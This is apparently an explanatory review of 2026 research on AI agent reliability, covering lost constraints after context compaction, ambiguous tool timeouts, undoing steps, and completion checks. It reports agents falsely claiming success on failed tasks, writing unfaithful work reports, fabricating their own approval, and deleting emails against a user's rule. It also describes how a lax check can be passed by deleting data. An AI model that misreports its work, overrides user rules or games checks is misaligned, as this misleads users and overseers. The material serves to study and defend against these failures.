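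The same study ran agents on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The task has three rules: no copying, no internet access and an original implementation. The summarizing prompt contained an explicit instruction to include "constraints, or preferences that should persist". On average, the first summary still omitted 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7. The model writes each new summary from a history that begins with the previous summary, so it cannot recover a rule once a summary omits it.

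Ordinary test scores barely show this loss. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same on the study's benchmarks whether compaction started at 160,000 tokens or 380,000, because their work was saved to disk.

It is less clear how often a lost rule leads to a violation. In ProgramBench, agents broke a rule after 0.6% of the summaries that had dropped it and 0.3% of those that had kept it. In the real sessions, among constraints that became relevant again, agents violated 29% of those dropped and 19% of those kept. Both differences could be due to chance. Compaction also can't explain most of Claude's violations in ProgramBench, since 10 of its 12 runs with violations broke a rule before the first compaction.

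The effect was much larger in the inbox test, probably because the rule there forbade the obvious next step, which was deleting the hundreds of useless emails the agent had just listed. In the coding sessions, half of the dropped constraints never came up again.

### Why one study found 17% and the other 81%

Part of the gap comes from which kinds of constraints each study counted. Feature requirements made up more than a third of the constraints in the coding sessions, and Wang and colleagues didn't test them. Without feature requirements, the survival rate in the coding sessions is 74%, which is still far above 17%.

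The model that writes the summary probably matters more. All the ProgramBench agents had the same three rules and summarizing prompt, but Claude Opus 4.6's summaries kept 83% of the rules on average, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4's and 9% for GPT-5.3-Codex's. The real sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The 17% mostly reflects smaller open models and two methods that don't write a summary.

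The rules behind the 17% figure were also harder to keep. They came at the very start of a long history and were often unrelated to the work, as with a request for metric units. In the real sessions, every constraint applied to the current task. The judging also differed. Salle and colleagues accepted a constraint if the summary clearly implied it, while Wang and colleagues' judge checked for a stated instruction.

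Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues, and none of the six methods they tried kept more than 28.6% of them, so the low rate is not mainly due to artificial rules. Developers can't use either study's average to predict how often their own agent will keep constraints. They have to measure this with the model, prompt and history lengths that the agent will actually use.

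### Keeping constraints outside the summary

The most effective remedy in these studies is to store constraints separately. In Wang and colleagues' version, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting rule to a list. At compaction, the harness puts the list after the summary. The list kept 90–95% of the rules in the three settings, and compliance on two-choice questions rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

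A better summarizing prompt helped less than the list. In the chat setting, an explicit instruction to preserve every constraint raised constraint survival from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, compared with 90% for the list. The list probably does better because the small model handles one short message at a time, so it doesn't have to pick the rule out of 100,000 tokens of other text.

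The test was fairly easy, though, because the rules began with "For the rest of this session", which made them simple to recognize. The small model also has instructions to ignore anything that applies only to the current task, so it would probably skip "$80 at most" and "put the refund on my gift card". A list for compound requests has to include such constraints too.

A file can also preserve permanent rules. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to put any rule that must survive compaction in the project's main instruction file. After the incident, Yue's agent similarly wrote the approval rule into its memory file.

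*Slipstream* checks the summary instead. While a model writes the summary, the agent keeps working from the full history. A judge then tests whether the summary contains what the agent needed during those steps. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points on coding and web research. But the check covers only two to four steps on average, so it can miss a prohibition that becomes relevant an hour later.

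None of these methods forces the agent to obey. Anthropic describes its instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". In the inbox test, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even when the rule was restated. Only a program that blocks the call can guarantee that a forbidden deletion doesn't happen.

### What a constraint store must record

Wang and colleagues define a side constraint as staying in force until the user revises or revokes it, or until its scope ends. However, their method only adds new rules to the list and skips duplicates. If the shop's customer first set a limit of $80 and later accepted a jacket for $95, the list would contain two limits, with nothing to show which one is valid.

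A usable store needs at least the following for each constraint (the last rule is an addition to the original request):

| Customer's words | Scope | What changes or ends it |
|---|---|---|
| "$80 at most" | The green jacket | The customer accepts $95, which replaces the limit |
| "Put the refund on my gift card" | The refund for the second order | The shop issues the refund |
| "Ask me before you cancel anything" | Every cancellation in this conversation | The customer withdraws the rule |

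Scope matters most when the user gives approval. If the customer agrees to cancel one order, the agent may cancel that order, but the rule still applies to the next one. If Yue had approved deleting 40 newsletters, the agent would still have needed her permission to delete anything else.

The store also has to remove expired rules, because models follow each instruction less reliably when they have more of them. But only the user's messages should change or revoke a rule. One agent in the inbox test produced its own approval, and a store that accepted the agent's text would have recorded it as genuine. Text in tool results, such as a claim of permission in an email, should not change rules either. If the user's message leaves it unclear whether a rule still holds, the agent should keep the rule and ask.

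## What happens when a tool fails partway through

An agent can remember every constraint and make the right calls in the right order, but still leave a job half done because a tool fails. Suppose the shop handles a cancellation and its refund as separate calls. The agent cancels the customer's second order, which cost $60, then asks the refund service to put $60 on the gift card. Ten seconds later, the harness reports that the refund call has timed out.

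### What a timeout leaves unknown

A timeout means only that no answer arrived in time. There are four possible reasons:

- The request never reached the refund service.
- The service received the request but failed before paying.
- The service paid the refund, but its answer got lost on the way back.
- The service is still processing the request and may pay later.

The agent gets the same message in all four cases, so it can't tell from the message what happened. Limbo, the benchmark in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), reproduces this problem by making the tool's response after an ambiguous failure byte-for-byte identical whether or not the action took place. But if a tool in Limbo reports that it is temporarily unavailable or that the agent has sent too many requests, the action hasn't happened, and the agent can wait and try again.

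After the refund call times out, the agent has three obvious options:

| Next step | If the refund went through | If it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The customer gets $120 instead of $60 | The customer gets $60, as intended |
| Stop | The customer has the money but no summary | The customer has neither the order nor the money |
| Carry on and send the summary | The summary is correct | The summary announces a refund that doesn't exist |

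As with the $95 jacket, the agent can finish the actions that don't depend on the answer, here the address change and the swap, and delay only the summary email.

### How agents respond to failures

*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 47 tasks in simulated apps for messaging, shopping, flights and stock trading. The agents had over 300 tools, and some calls failed unpredictably. A run counted as correct only if the agent made every required change and no others. Three human volunteers did the same tasks with the same tools.

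| | Required changes made | Tasks fully correct | Valid calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98% | 94% | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 55% | 10.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 45% | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 75% | 42% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 25% | 19% | 2.6 |

Gemini 3 Flash made most of the required changes but got only 55% of the tasks entirely right, so many of its failed runs must have ended with the job partly done or with an unwanted change. GPT-5.1 usually failed by doing very little. Li and colleagues found that it often gave up politely after an error, which they call "strategic defeatism". Giving up early does little damage, and GPT-5.1 made fewer unwanted changes than any other model. These scores don't separate the effect of tool failures from that of other difficulties, such as choosing among 300 tools.

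*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of failures more directly. The benchmark has 327 shop tasks and 1,665 tools, which the agent has to find by searching. In some tests, it replaces tools the agent needs with broken ones, but always leaves at least one working route to the answer. GPT-5.4 solved 51.9% of the tasks when nothing was broken, about 30% when only one route remained, and 11.4% when that route was the longest one.

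Failures that returned no error did the most harm. A broken tool for checking refunds might return the status "tuna". Agents used the value from such a tool in a later call 42% of the time (56% for GPT-5.4), but never did so when the tool returned an explicit error. They were much better at reading tool descriptions than at doubting results, since they rarely chose a tool meant for a different job.

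Encouraging agents to try harder helped little. When an agent was about to stop with a wrong answer, the software told it to keep exploring, up to five times per task. Most models gained less than 5 percentage points. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) similarly finds that agents fail with unreliable tools mainly because they miss anomalies or recover badly, less because they make too few calls.

The models also ended their failed runs differently, even when no tools were blocked:

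- GPT-5.4 gave up in 77% of them, although its instructions stated that every task could be solved.
- Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without finding an answer in 91%.
- DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a wrong answer in 59%.

A wrong answer is the worst of these for a shop, because nothing alerts the staff to the problem.

All the tools in *PlanBench-XL* only look things up, so an agent can safely repeat any call. Repeating a call that changes something is riskier. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) finds that when agents simply retry after an ambiguous failure, they often repeat actions that had already succeeded.

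A general instruction to retry after errors would therefore help an agent that gives up too easily, but it could also make the agent pay the customer twice. *RetryBench* (2026) accounts for this by penalizing any unjustified retry after a timeout, even if it doesn't cause a duplicate payment. An agent that repeats the refund without checking whether the first request went through has made a mistake, even if that request failed.

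### Making a retry harmless

One remedy is to let the refund service recognize a repeated request:

1. Before the call, the harness creates an identifier for this particular refund and saves it.
2. When the service pays, it stores the identifier together with the result.
3. If another request arrives with the same identifier, the service returns the stored result and doesn't pay again.

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, so the identifier is called an idempotency key. The harness should create the key, because a model might make up a new one for the retry. The service has to store the key and make the payment in a single step. Otherwise, a crash between the two could leave a payment with no stored key to match against a retry.

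Some actions are safe to repeat without a key. Setting an address twice has the same result as setting it once, and the shop rejects a second cancellation because the order is no longer pending. Refunds and emails do need a key, because a second refund costs the shop money and a second email reaches the customer.

Idempotency keys work only if the service supports them, and many services delete them after a while. If the agent retries after the key has expired, the service treats the retry as a new refund.

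### Checking before a retry

If the service doesn't support keys, the agent can check whether the refund exists and retry only if it doesn't. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, adding this check significantly reduced duplicates in every setting tested.

But the check can still fail if the first request is merely slow, as Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*. For example:

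| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent requests the refund |
| 10 s | The call times out |
| 12 s | The agent looks for the refund and finds none |
| 13 s | The agent requests the refund again |
| 15 s | The service carries out the first request |
| 16 s | The service carries out the second request |

The look-up gave the correct answer at 12 seconds, but the customer still received $120. Retrying safely without a key depends on how long a request can stay pending. If the service guarantees that no request takes effect after 30 seconds, the agent can wait that long, look again and retry if the refund is still missing. It must also allow for any delay before a new refund shows up in the look-up.

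The look-up has to find this particular refund. The gift card's balance isn't enough, because the customer may have spent some of it or received money from another source.

### Holding actions back

Some actions can wait until the rest of the work has succeeded. For example, the harness can hold the summary email in an outbox, a list of actions that are ready but not yet carried out. A program sends the email once the service has confirmed the refund. If the refund fails, the email is still a draft and the agent can correct it.

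Holding a call back works well for emails because no other step in the request needs their results. It works less well for the refund, since the agent may need the refund's confirmation number for the email. Holding the refund back also only postpones the problem, because the call can still time out when the program releases it.

### Undoing earlier steps

Another remedy is compensation, a later action that undoes the effect of an earlier one. The idea comes from database research in the 1980s. When a job was too long to run as one all-or-nothing step, researchers split it into smaller steps, each with its own undo action. If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight.

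Steps are undone in reverse order because later ones may depend on earlier ones. In the shop, swapping the jacket closes the order to address changes. If the shop allowed customers to reverse a swap, the agent would have to do so before restoring the old address.

Compensation is a tool call and can time out like any other, so it needs the same protection against duplicates. It also can't restore the cancelled order, because the agent has no function that reopens one. The best the agent can do is complete the refund.

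### Why harmless retries are not enough

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested several of these remedies with fault injection, which means making tools fail on purpose during a test. The experiment used 96 saved model responses, each proposing an action such as updating a support ticket. Xu replayed them against a simulated target under ten kinds of fault:

| Group | Faults |
|---|---|
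| Permission | Invalid or outdated authorization |
| Crashes | After the runtime records the planned action; just before the action takes effect; just after it takes effect |
| Communication | A lost or delayed response; the same request arriving twice |
| Records | Failure to save the evidence; failure to mark the action as complete; tampering with the evidence |
| Interruptions | A pause or sudden stop |

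The full setup wrote each action into a ledger before starting it, gave it an identifier that the target recognized, and checked the target after a crash. It also stored sealed evidence of what had happened. Xu compared it with three simpler setups that had no protection against repeated actions, and with three versions that each lacked one part of the full setup. The counts below were the same on Windows and Linux:

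| Setup | Repeated actions | Outcome unknown after a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three simpler setups | 117 of 200 | 34 of 100 |
| Full setup | 0 of 200 | 0 of 100 |
| Full setup without the check of the target | 0 of 200 | 100 of 100 |

Without the check, the system never duplicated an action, but it also never determined whether an interrupted action had taken effect. In the shop, the customer would get at most one refund, but the agent couldn't tell whether the refund had gone through, so it couldn't write the summary or close the request.

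Xu separately tested lost and delayed responses, which are closest to the shop's timeout. The full setup never repeated the action, while each simpler setup repeated it in 66 of 100 trials. In the other 34 trials, the action was a status change that the target accepted only once, much like the shop's cancellation. When the setup didn't check the target, the outcome again stayed unknown in every trial that Xu could observe.

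This result partly reflects how Xu's runtime handles unfinished actions. If the same request comes up again, the runtime reports the outcome as unknown instead of resending the request. A different runtime could resend it with the same identifier and get the outcome from the stored result, if the service returns one.

Without the ledger and its related protections, the system still avoided duplicates but recovered in only 200 of 300 trials, compared with all 300 for the full setup. Actions also took effect without a final entry in the system's own records.

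All this protection slowed the system down. The full setup handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. On Windows, it added about 0.09 seconds to the median action and about 1.3 seconds to the slowest 5%. The median delay is small compared with the time a model needs to write a reply. A more serious problem is that the full setup does not mark an action as complete without saved evidence. When Xu made evidence fail to save, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

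The experiment covers only 24 distinct cases and one simulated target, so the thousands of trials give less evidence than their number suggests. It also used saved responses, so it can't show how a model would react if told that an outcome is unknown.

### Three recovery systems

Three recent systems combine these remedies in different ways. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back changes and messages until a program has checked the whole task. *Robust Agent Compensation* (RAC; Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) logs every call and undoes completed actions if the task fails. Zhu and colleagues' method chooses the next step based on what the agent can and can't know about earlier steps.

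| System | What it assumes about the tools | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | Every call goes through it, and each tool declares what it reads, changes and sends | 45 tasks that lead to a policy violation; 15 rollbacks after a failed step | Stopped all 45 violations; all 15 rollbacks worked |
| RAC | A tool with no known undo has no side effects | Booking three flights when the third always fails | Left no bookings behind in 2 of 3 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0 of 3 with GPT-5.4 |
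| Evidence-guided recovery | Someone has listed the possible outcomes and delays of every call | 58 pairs of runs with two small models | Confirmed safe completion in 30 runs with advice from a planner and 9 without |

The results can't be ranked because each system faced a different problem.

Cordon's rollback test ran five scripted failures three times each and checked whether the agent's next step worked afterwards. Cordon passed all 15 trials. Restoring the files with Git, a common version-control program, passed none of them, but passed 12 when it also deleted leftover files. Cordon was also tested on 45 tasks involving policy violations rather than tool failures. In one, a cleanup command would have deleted far too many files, and Cordon discarded the deletions before they took effect. Methods based on existing defenses stopped only 14 of the 45 violations in time.

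These rollbacks apply only to local files. Cordon can't undo a refund or an email once it has released them, and it doesn't resend an action with an uncertain outcome unless there is evidence that the first attempt failed. It would also check the refund and the email before releasing either, so the refund could still time out afterwards. The shop would also need a rule that the email waits for the refund's confirmation. Cordon doesn't seem to interfere with ordinary work, since agents solved 90.0% of a set of τ-bench tasks with it and 87.5% without it.

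**Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)** retries a failed call if the error looks temporary, then tries an alternative tool. If neither works, it undoes the completed steps in reverse order and tells the agent what happened. It gets each tool's undo action from the developer's settings or the tool's description, or uses a model to find one.

On τ²-bench's shop tasks, RAC raised success from 90% to 100% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, though a run could also succeed by handing the customer to a human. In the flight-booking test, an ordinary agent failed all three runs with either model. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with the older model and in none with the newer GPT-5.4. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance, but the failures show that a stronger model doesn't guarantee a clean rollback.

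The published design would handle the shop's timeout poorly. A timeout looks temporary, so RAC would probably retry the refund, and could pay the customer twice if the service doesn't recognize repeated requests. If the retries failed, RAC would log the refund as failed and might not reverse it even if the money had arrived. It would then undo the address change, which the customer wants regardless of the refund. It would leave the cancellation and any sent email in place, because neither has an undo action.

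Perera and colleagues made the assumption about missing undos because RAC would block harmless tools, such as one that prints text, if it stopped whenever it couldn't find an undo. Labelling each tool as read-only, reversible or irreversible can avoid the problem.

Systems that undo work automatically can also do so needlessly. SagaLLM, an earlier system, relies on a model to plan the work and the steps to undo it. In one test by Perera and colleagues, it kept replanning after a permanent failure and ran about 34,000 unnecessary undo steps. They had to repair SagaLLM's code before they could run it, so the original might behave differently.

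**Evidence-guided recovery** keeps a list of every situation that fits what the agent has seen. After the refund times out, the list includes "paid", "not paid" and "still pending". A program blocks an action if it would cause harm in any of these situations, so the agent can't issue a second refund without a key until "paid" and "still pending" have been ruled out. The program accepts the task as complete only if every situation left on the list satisfies the request.

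In the test with two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, this safety check applied whether or not the model received a planner's advice. The check blocked 317 of 399 proposed actions (79%) as unsafe without the advice, and 123 of 272 (45%) with it. The advice helped, but the models still needed the check to stop unsafe actions.

An elaborate planner may not be necessary. In a separate test without language models, the planner safely completed 28 of 37 cases, and so did each of three simpler methods. One of these checks the state first where it can and waits if necessary. The planner took 9.5 seconds of computing in total to choose its actions, while the simpler methods took about 0.14 seconds each. Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether advice from a simpler method would help the models as much.

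The method's main weakness is that its list of possible outcomes may be incomplete. Real services rarely document every way a call can end or how long it can take, and the safety check can't protect against an outcome missing from the list. In three of the 37 cases, the service offered no look-up, and no method could confirm that the task was complete. The agent should hand such cases to a person.

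### Actions with no undo

None of these systems can undo everything. In the shop, most of the actions are hard or impossible to reverse:

| Action | Possible undo |
|---|---|
| Address change | Change it back, but only before the jacket swap |
| Jacket swap | None, because the shop allows one item change per order |
| Cancellation | None; a new order may cost more, or the item may have sold out |
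| Refund | Charge the gift card, if the customer hasn't spent the money |
| Summary email | None; a correction only adds a second email |

Actions by other companies can be just as final. If a courier has already delivered a parcel, the shop can ask the customer to return it, but that takes time and depends on the customer.

The agent should therefore take irreversible actions as late as the request allows. If several of them should either all happen or not happen at all, it should usually start with the one most likely to fail. Suppose the customer wants to cancel the second order only if they get the green jacket, and the swap fails 10% of the time and the cancellation 1%. If the agent cancels first, 0.99 × 0.10 ≈ 10% of runs end with the order cancelled and no green jacket. If it swaps first, 0.90 × 0.01 ≈ 1% end with the green jacket but the second order not cancelled.

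Sometimes an irreversible action has to come early. The agent can't issue the refund until it cancels the order, so it can't test the refund first. But before cancelling, it can check whether the gift card exists, is active and can take another $60. This doesn't prevent the refund from timing out, but it catches foreseeable problems while the customer still has the order.

If the refund's outcome stays unknown, the agent should hand the case to a person who can find out. Zhu and colleagues recommend a handoff note that lists the exact requests made, their known effects, the remaining possibilities and the permitted next steps. The shop's note should state that the second order is cancelled, give the refund request's identifier and time, and warn against issuing another refund before someone has checked the first.

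## How unfinished work is reported as finished

An agent that can't confirm a refund should say so and hand the case to a person. Instead, it may tell the customer that everything is done, and in most agent systems that message also ends the run.

### How an agent stops

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, looked up the stopping rules of 17 widely used agent frameworks. In 13 of them, the loop ends on a signal from the model, usually a reply without a tool call. Some frameworks look for an agreed phrase such as "CAMEL_TASK_DONE", and others give the model a special tool for finishing. Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage rather than at random, so 13 of 17 is only a rough guide to agents in general.

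Under the most common rule, the loop stops at any reply without a tool call, whatever the reply says. If the shop's agent writes "I've changed the address and will now swap the jacket" but leaves out the call, the loop stops with only one of the four actions done. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, records such a run as "finished", although it has a separate status for runs that are stuck.

Often nothing checks the agent's last message against the end state. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a harness that DeepSeek published in August 2026. The harness's documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration" and leaves an independent check for later.

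### How often the last message is false

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often agents claim success after failing, using 9,876 runs by eight models on τ²-bench. In the airline and shop tasks, agents claimed success in a little under half of their failed runs. If they also claimed success in every successful run, about 12% of their success claims were false.

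False claims of success varied widely by model, appearing in 13% of GPT-5.2's failed runs and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen's written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action must have worked, without any check. Advani identified the claims by searching for typical phrases, and human readers agreed with the result in 91.5% of sampled cases.

In τ²-bench's telecom tasks, agents claimed success in only 3% of failed runs. The simulated customer can check whether the phone works, and this may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. A shop's customer, by contrast, may not discover a mistake until the parcel goes to the wrong address. But with only one set of tasks where the customer can check the result, other differences could also explain the low figure.

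Asking a second model to read the conversation did little to catch false successes. In Advani's test, the best of five judge models found 13% of them when it flagged 10% of the runs for review, hardly better than picking runs at random. The judges treated confident wording as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word counts found 72% of the false successes, though half of its flags were false alarms. All five judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

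### False claims in work reports

Coding agents usually end with a longer report, which the developer may read instead of the code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied such reports in real conversations. They collected cases in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 of these unfaithful claims into four categories:

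| Category | Example | Share of the 339 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | "Done", although part of the work is missing | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations | The agent reports 14 open to-do items, but there are 10 | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | The agent states a guess about a bug's cause as fact | 12.4% |
| Misattributed evidence | The agent credits the old version's health check to the new version | 8.3% |

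The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. The 69.3% is a share of the unfaithful claims that a developer noticed and the agent conceded, not of all reports. To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues also drew a separate random sample of 435 reports and found at least one such claim in 37.2% of them. That figure can include reports that get a detail wrong about a job the agent completed, so it isn't the rate of unfinished work.

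In one case, a developer wanted an agent to update a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the main project instead of a contributor's copy of the project, which the pull request drew on. The tests checked the code but not where the agent uploaded it. The developer noticed only because the pull request still showed conflicts.

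Yang and colleagues also built a detector, which has GPT-6 Astra compare each claim in a report with the trace. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model found 60% when they simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims. The detector did far better than Advani's judges, perhaps because it uses a newer model and checks one claim at a time. But it checks only the claims a report makes, so it can't detect the omission when a summary describes the jacket accurately and leaves out the second order.

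### Progress reports during a task

A harness could also require progress reports from the model during a task. Wang and colleagues tried this on τ²-bench's telecom tasks by requiring the agent to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. A program determined the correct tag from the state of the simulated environment.

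Of the 11 models that ran the full set of tasks, four hardly ever wrote the tag. Among the others, accuracy depended on the stage of the work:

| Model | Correct before acting | Correct mid-task | Correct after completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% | 12% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 48% |

GPT-6 Astra wrapped its replies in a data format that the strict grader rejected, so its figures come from a second grading with the wrapper removed.

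The older models mostly erred by naming a stage they had already passed. In the five models that did worst mid-task, only 10% to 18% of the wrong mid-task tags were premature claims of completion. GPT-6 Astra's errors came at the end, where it described finished tasks as unfinished. Some of this caution is reasonable, such as never writing "completed" before the customer had confirmed the fix or after passing the customer to a human. But a harness that relied on its tags would keep many finished tasks running.

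Models can also report the same work differently when the circumstances change. In a separate test with nine models, Wang and colleagues removed the tool for the last step and told the models that another system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6% to 64%. The models may have meant that they had nothing left to do, but a customer would take "completed" to mean that the refund had arrived.

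Requiring progress reports may also reduce task completion. In another experiment, eight models worked through 12 scripted scenarios six times each. They completed 40.8% of the tasks with the reporting instructions and 53.8% without them. The instructions themselves may not have caused the drop, because the stopping rule also differed. With the instructions, the harness ended the run whenever a tag was missing, which happened in 22.7% of runs, mostly with two of the models. Premature claims of completion ended only 1.6% of runs.

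Wang and colleagues also had the harness decide whether to continue, based on the state of the environment. Agents completed 81.1% of the tasks when its message included permission to continue with default values for missing details, and 40.8% when it did not, so moving the decision out of the model was not enough by itself. That permission would be risky in the shop, where the default might send the refund to the original payment method instead of the gift card.

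### A check the agent can't alter

Bhardwaj and colleagues give the stopping decision to a separate program, called a gate. The loop then works like this:

1. The agent works until it stops.
2. The harness looks for changes to the gate or its reference data. If the agent has altered either, the run ends.
3. The gate inspects the work, and the harness records the verdict.
4. A pass ends the run as done. A rejection gives the agent another attempt, up to a fixed limit. If the gate can't tell, the run ends with an error.

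The agent's claim to have finished doesn't affect any of these steps. A run that ends as done has therefore always passed the gate, though the gate may be wrong.

The gate should return "reject" when the agent caused the problem and "can't tell" when it didn't. If the summary email doesn't exist, the gate should reject the work, because writing the email was the agent's job. If the order database is down, the gate should return "can't tell", and another attempt by the agent won't help.

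In Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests, no agent reached "done" merely by declaring success. The researchers also ran four agents on four tasks each. All 16 runs passed on the first attempt, so these tasks were too easy to show whether a gate helps agents finish more work.

The gate never reads the agent's account of its work, so persuasive wording can't influence it. A gate for the shop still needs a record of which calls the agent made and when. The harness can make that record itself, including the calls and their results but not the agent's comments on them.

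The gate also needs to know which order and which address the customer meant. Since the customer approves the details of each change, the harness can save them where the agent can't edit them, and the gate can compare the work with those. For the eight requirements, the check could look like this:

| Requirement | The check passes if | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Change the address | The first order has the approved address | End state |
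| Swap the jacket | The first order contains exactly one jacket, the approved green one, and its other items are unchanged | End state |
| Cancel the second order | The order's status is "cancelled" | End state |
| Email a summary | The agent sent exactly one summary to the customer, its amounts match the databases, and it explains every change clearly | Trace, end state and judgement |
| Address change before swap | The first order has both the new address and the green jacket | End state |
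| At most $80 | The price charged for the jacket is $80 or less | End state |
| Refund to the gift card | Exactly one refund exists for the second order, it is complete, it is for $60, and it went to the gift card | End state |
| Email last | The agent sent the email after the other changes and the refund were confirmed | Trace |

Six of the eight can be checked from the end state alone, including the order of the address change and the swap, because a late address change fails. Checking that the email was sent last requires the trace. A program can check the email's recipient and amounts, but a person or a model has to judge whether the text is clear. Choosing the jacket may also have required judgement, for example if the catalogue calls it "sage", but the customer settled that by approving the choice.

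The harness should run the six end-state checks before it sends the email and the other two afterwards. If it ran all eight at the end, it might detect a missing refund only after the customer had read that the money was on its way.

Handling a rejection also takes more care here than in a coding task, where the agent can usually rewrite a file. If the jacket swap has locked the wrong address into the order, another attempt can't fix it. The gate should report which requirement failed, and the harness should send the agent back only for repairs that are still possible and leave the rest to a person.

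### When the check is wrong or incomplete

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their own gates by damaging finished work and checking whether the gates rejected it. They found 47 defects in gates that had already passed review. In many cases, a gate passed work because the thing it was supposed to check was missing. One bookkeeping gate required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An agent could satisfy both conditions by deleting all the transactions.

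The shop's check could easily have the same flaw. "Every jacket in the order is green and costs at most $80" is true of an order with no jacket, and "No refund went anywhere except the gift card" is true if the shop never issued a refund. The table therefore requires exactly one jacket and exactly one refund. The refund requirement also catches a duplicate refund.

A check can also go wrong if it relies only on what the agent wrote. For example, it might compare the refund amount in the agent's summary email with the amount in the agent's tool call. These can match even if the refund service has paid nothing, so the check has to get the amount from the service's records.

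After repairing the defects, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the gates accepted none of 209 damaged pieces of work. They then tried a new kind of damage that kept the structure but removed the content, and the gates accepted 14 of 60 pieces damaged this way (23.3%). For example, some gates passed legal documents that had all the required headings but no text under them. The first result showed only that the gates could catch the kinds of damage used to repair them. In the shop, a check that looks only for a sent email titled "Summary" would accept an empty email with that title.

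Extra attempts make a lenient check more dangerous, because the run ends as soon as one attempt passes. If each faulty attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of four passes is 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%.

Checks can also be too strict. If a check looks for the word "green" in the catalogue and the customer approved a jacket listed as "sage", it will reject correct work, and the agent might then send a second email or try to undo the swap. People who write checks seem to overlook wrong rejections more easily than wrong acceptances. Of six defects that Bhardwaj and colleagues found by hand, the gate's documentation mentioned three of the four that accepted bad work and neither of the two that rejected good work. Six defects are too few to establish a pattern, but a possible reason is that people writing a check naturally think about the errors they want it to catch.

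For requirements that need judgement, Bhardwaj and colleagues allow a model as a second judge, but the work passes only if the ordinary program accepts it too. If the refund is missing, the work fails even if the model approves the email because of its confident tone. The model can still reject good work, and the program can't catch the model's mistakes about whether the email is clear, because only the model checks that.

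The databases may also differ from what the customer sees. *LiveUIBench* (2026) tests agents in app workflows and checks both the service's data and the visible result. When the two checks disagreed, the visible result failed more often. The shop's check could therefore also load the customer's order page and look for the new address there.

Finally, a separate check can pass a run in which the agent misunderstood the request. Suppose a customer with three orders asks the agent to cancel "my other order", and the agent picks the wrong one. A hurried customer may approve the cancellation without checking the order number. The gate would then confirm that the agent had cancelled the approved order, and the run would be marked as done.

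## Enforcing order and constraints in code

A check at the end of the run comes too late if the jacket swap has already locked the old address into the order. The harness can stop the swap in time because every tool call passes through it before running. It can compare each call with written rules and refuse to run any that breaks one. The rules are then enforced even if the model fails to apply them or compaction has removed them from the text the model receives.

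In the shop, such a program could enforce all four constraints: the address change comes before the swap, the amount is at most $80, the refund goes to the gift card, and the email is sent last. The four actions themselves would still depend on the model.

### How Agent-C checks a call

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about the order of tool calls. Developers write the rules with five patterns:

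| Pattern | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Before(A, B) | Whenever the agent calls A, it must have called B earlier |
| After(A, B) | Whenever the agent calls A, it must call B later |
| Seq(A, B) | The agent must call A and, at some later point, B |
| Forall(A) | Every call to A must meet a condition |
| Exists(A) | At least one call to A must meet a condition |

The first three patterns also take a condition for each of the two calls. A condition can compare arguments, for example to make sure that both calls concern the same order. It can also refer to the current state of the databases, which Agent-C reads through small functions that the tools' developers supply. In this style, the shop's address-before-swap rule looks like this:

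```
Before(
  swap_item(order = o1),       o1 == "first order",
  change_address(order = o2),  o2 == o1 && state(has_new_address(o1)) == true
)
```

Before the agent swaps an item in the first order, it must have called the address change on that order, and the order must now have the new address. Suppose the agent has only looked things up so far and proposes the swap:

1. Agent-C adds the proposed swap to the end of the trace, which here also includes the relevant database state.
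2. It translates the trace and the rules into logical formulas and gives them to Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of conditions can all hold at once.
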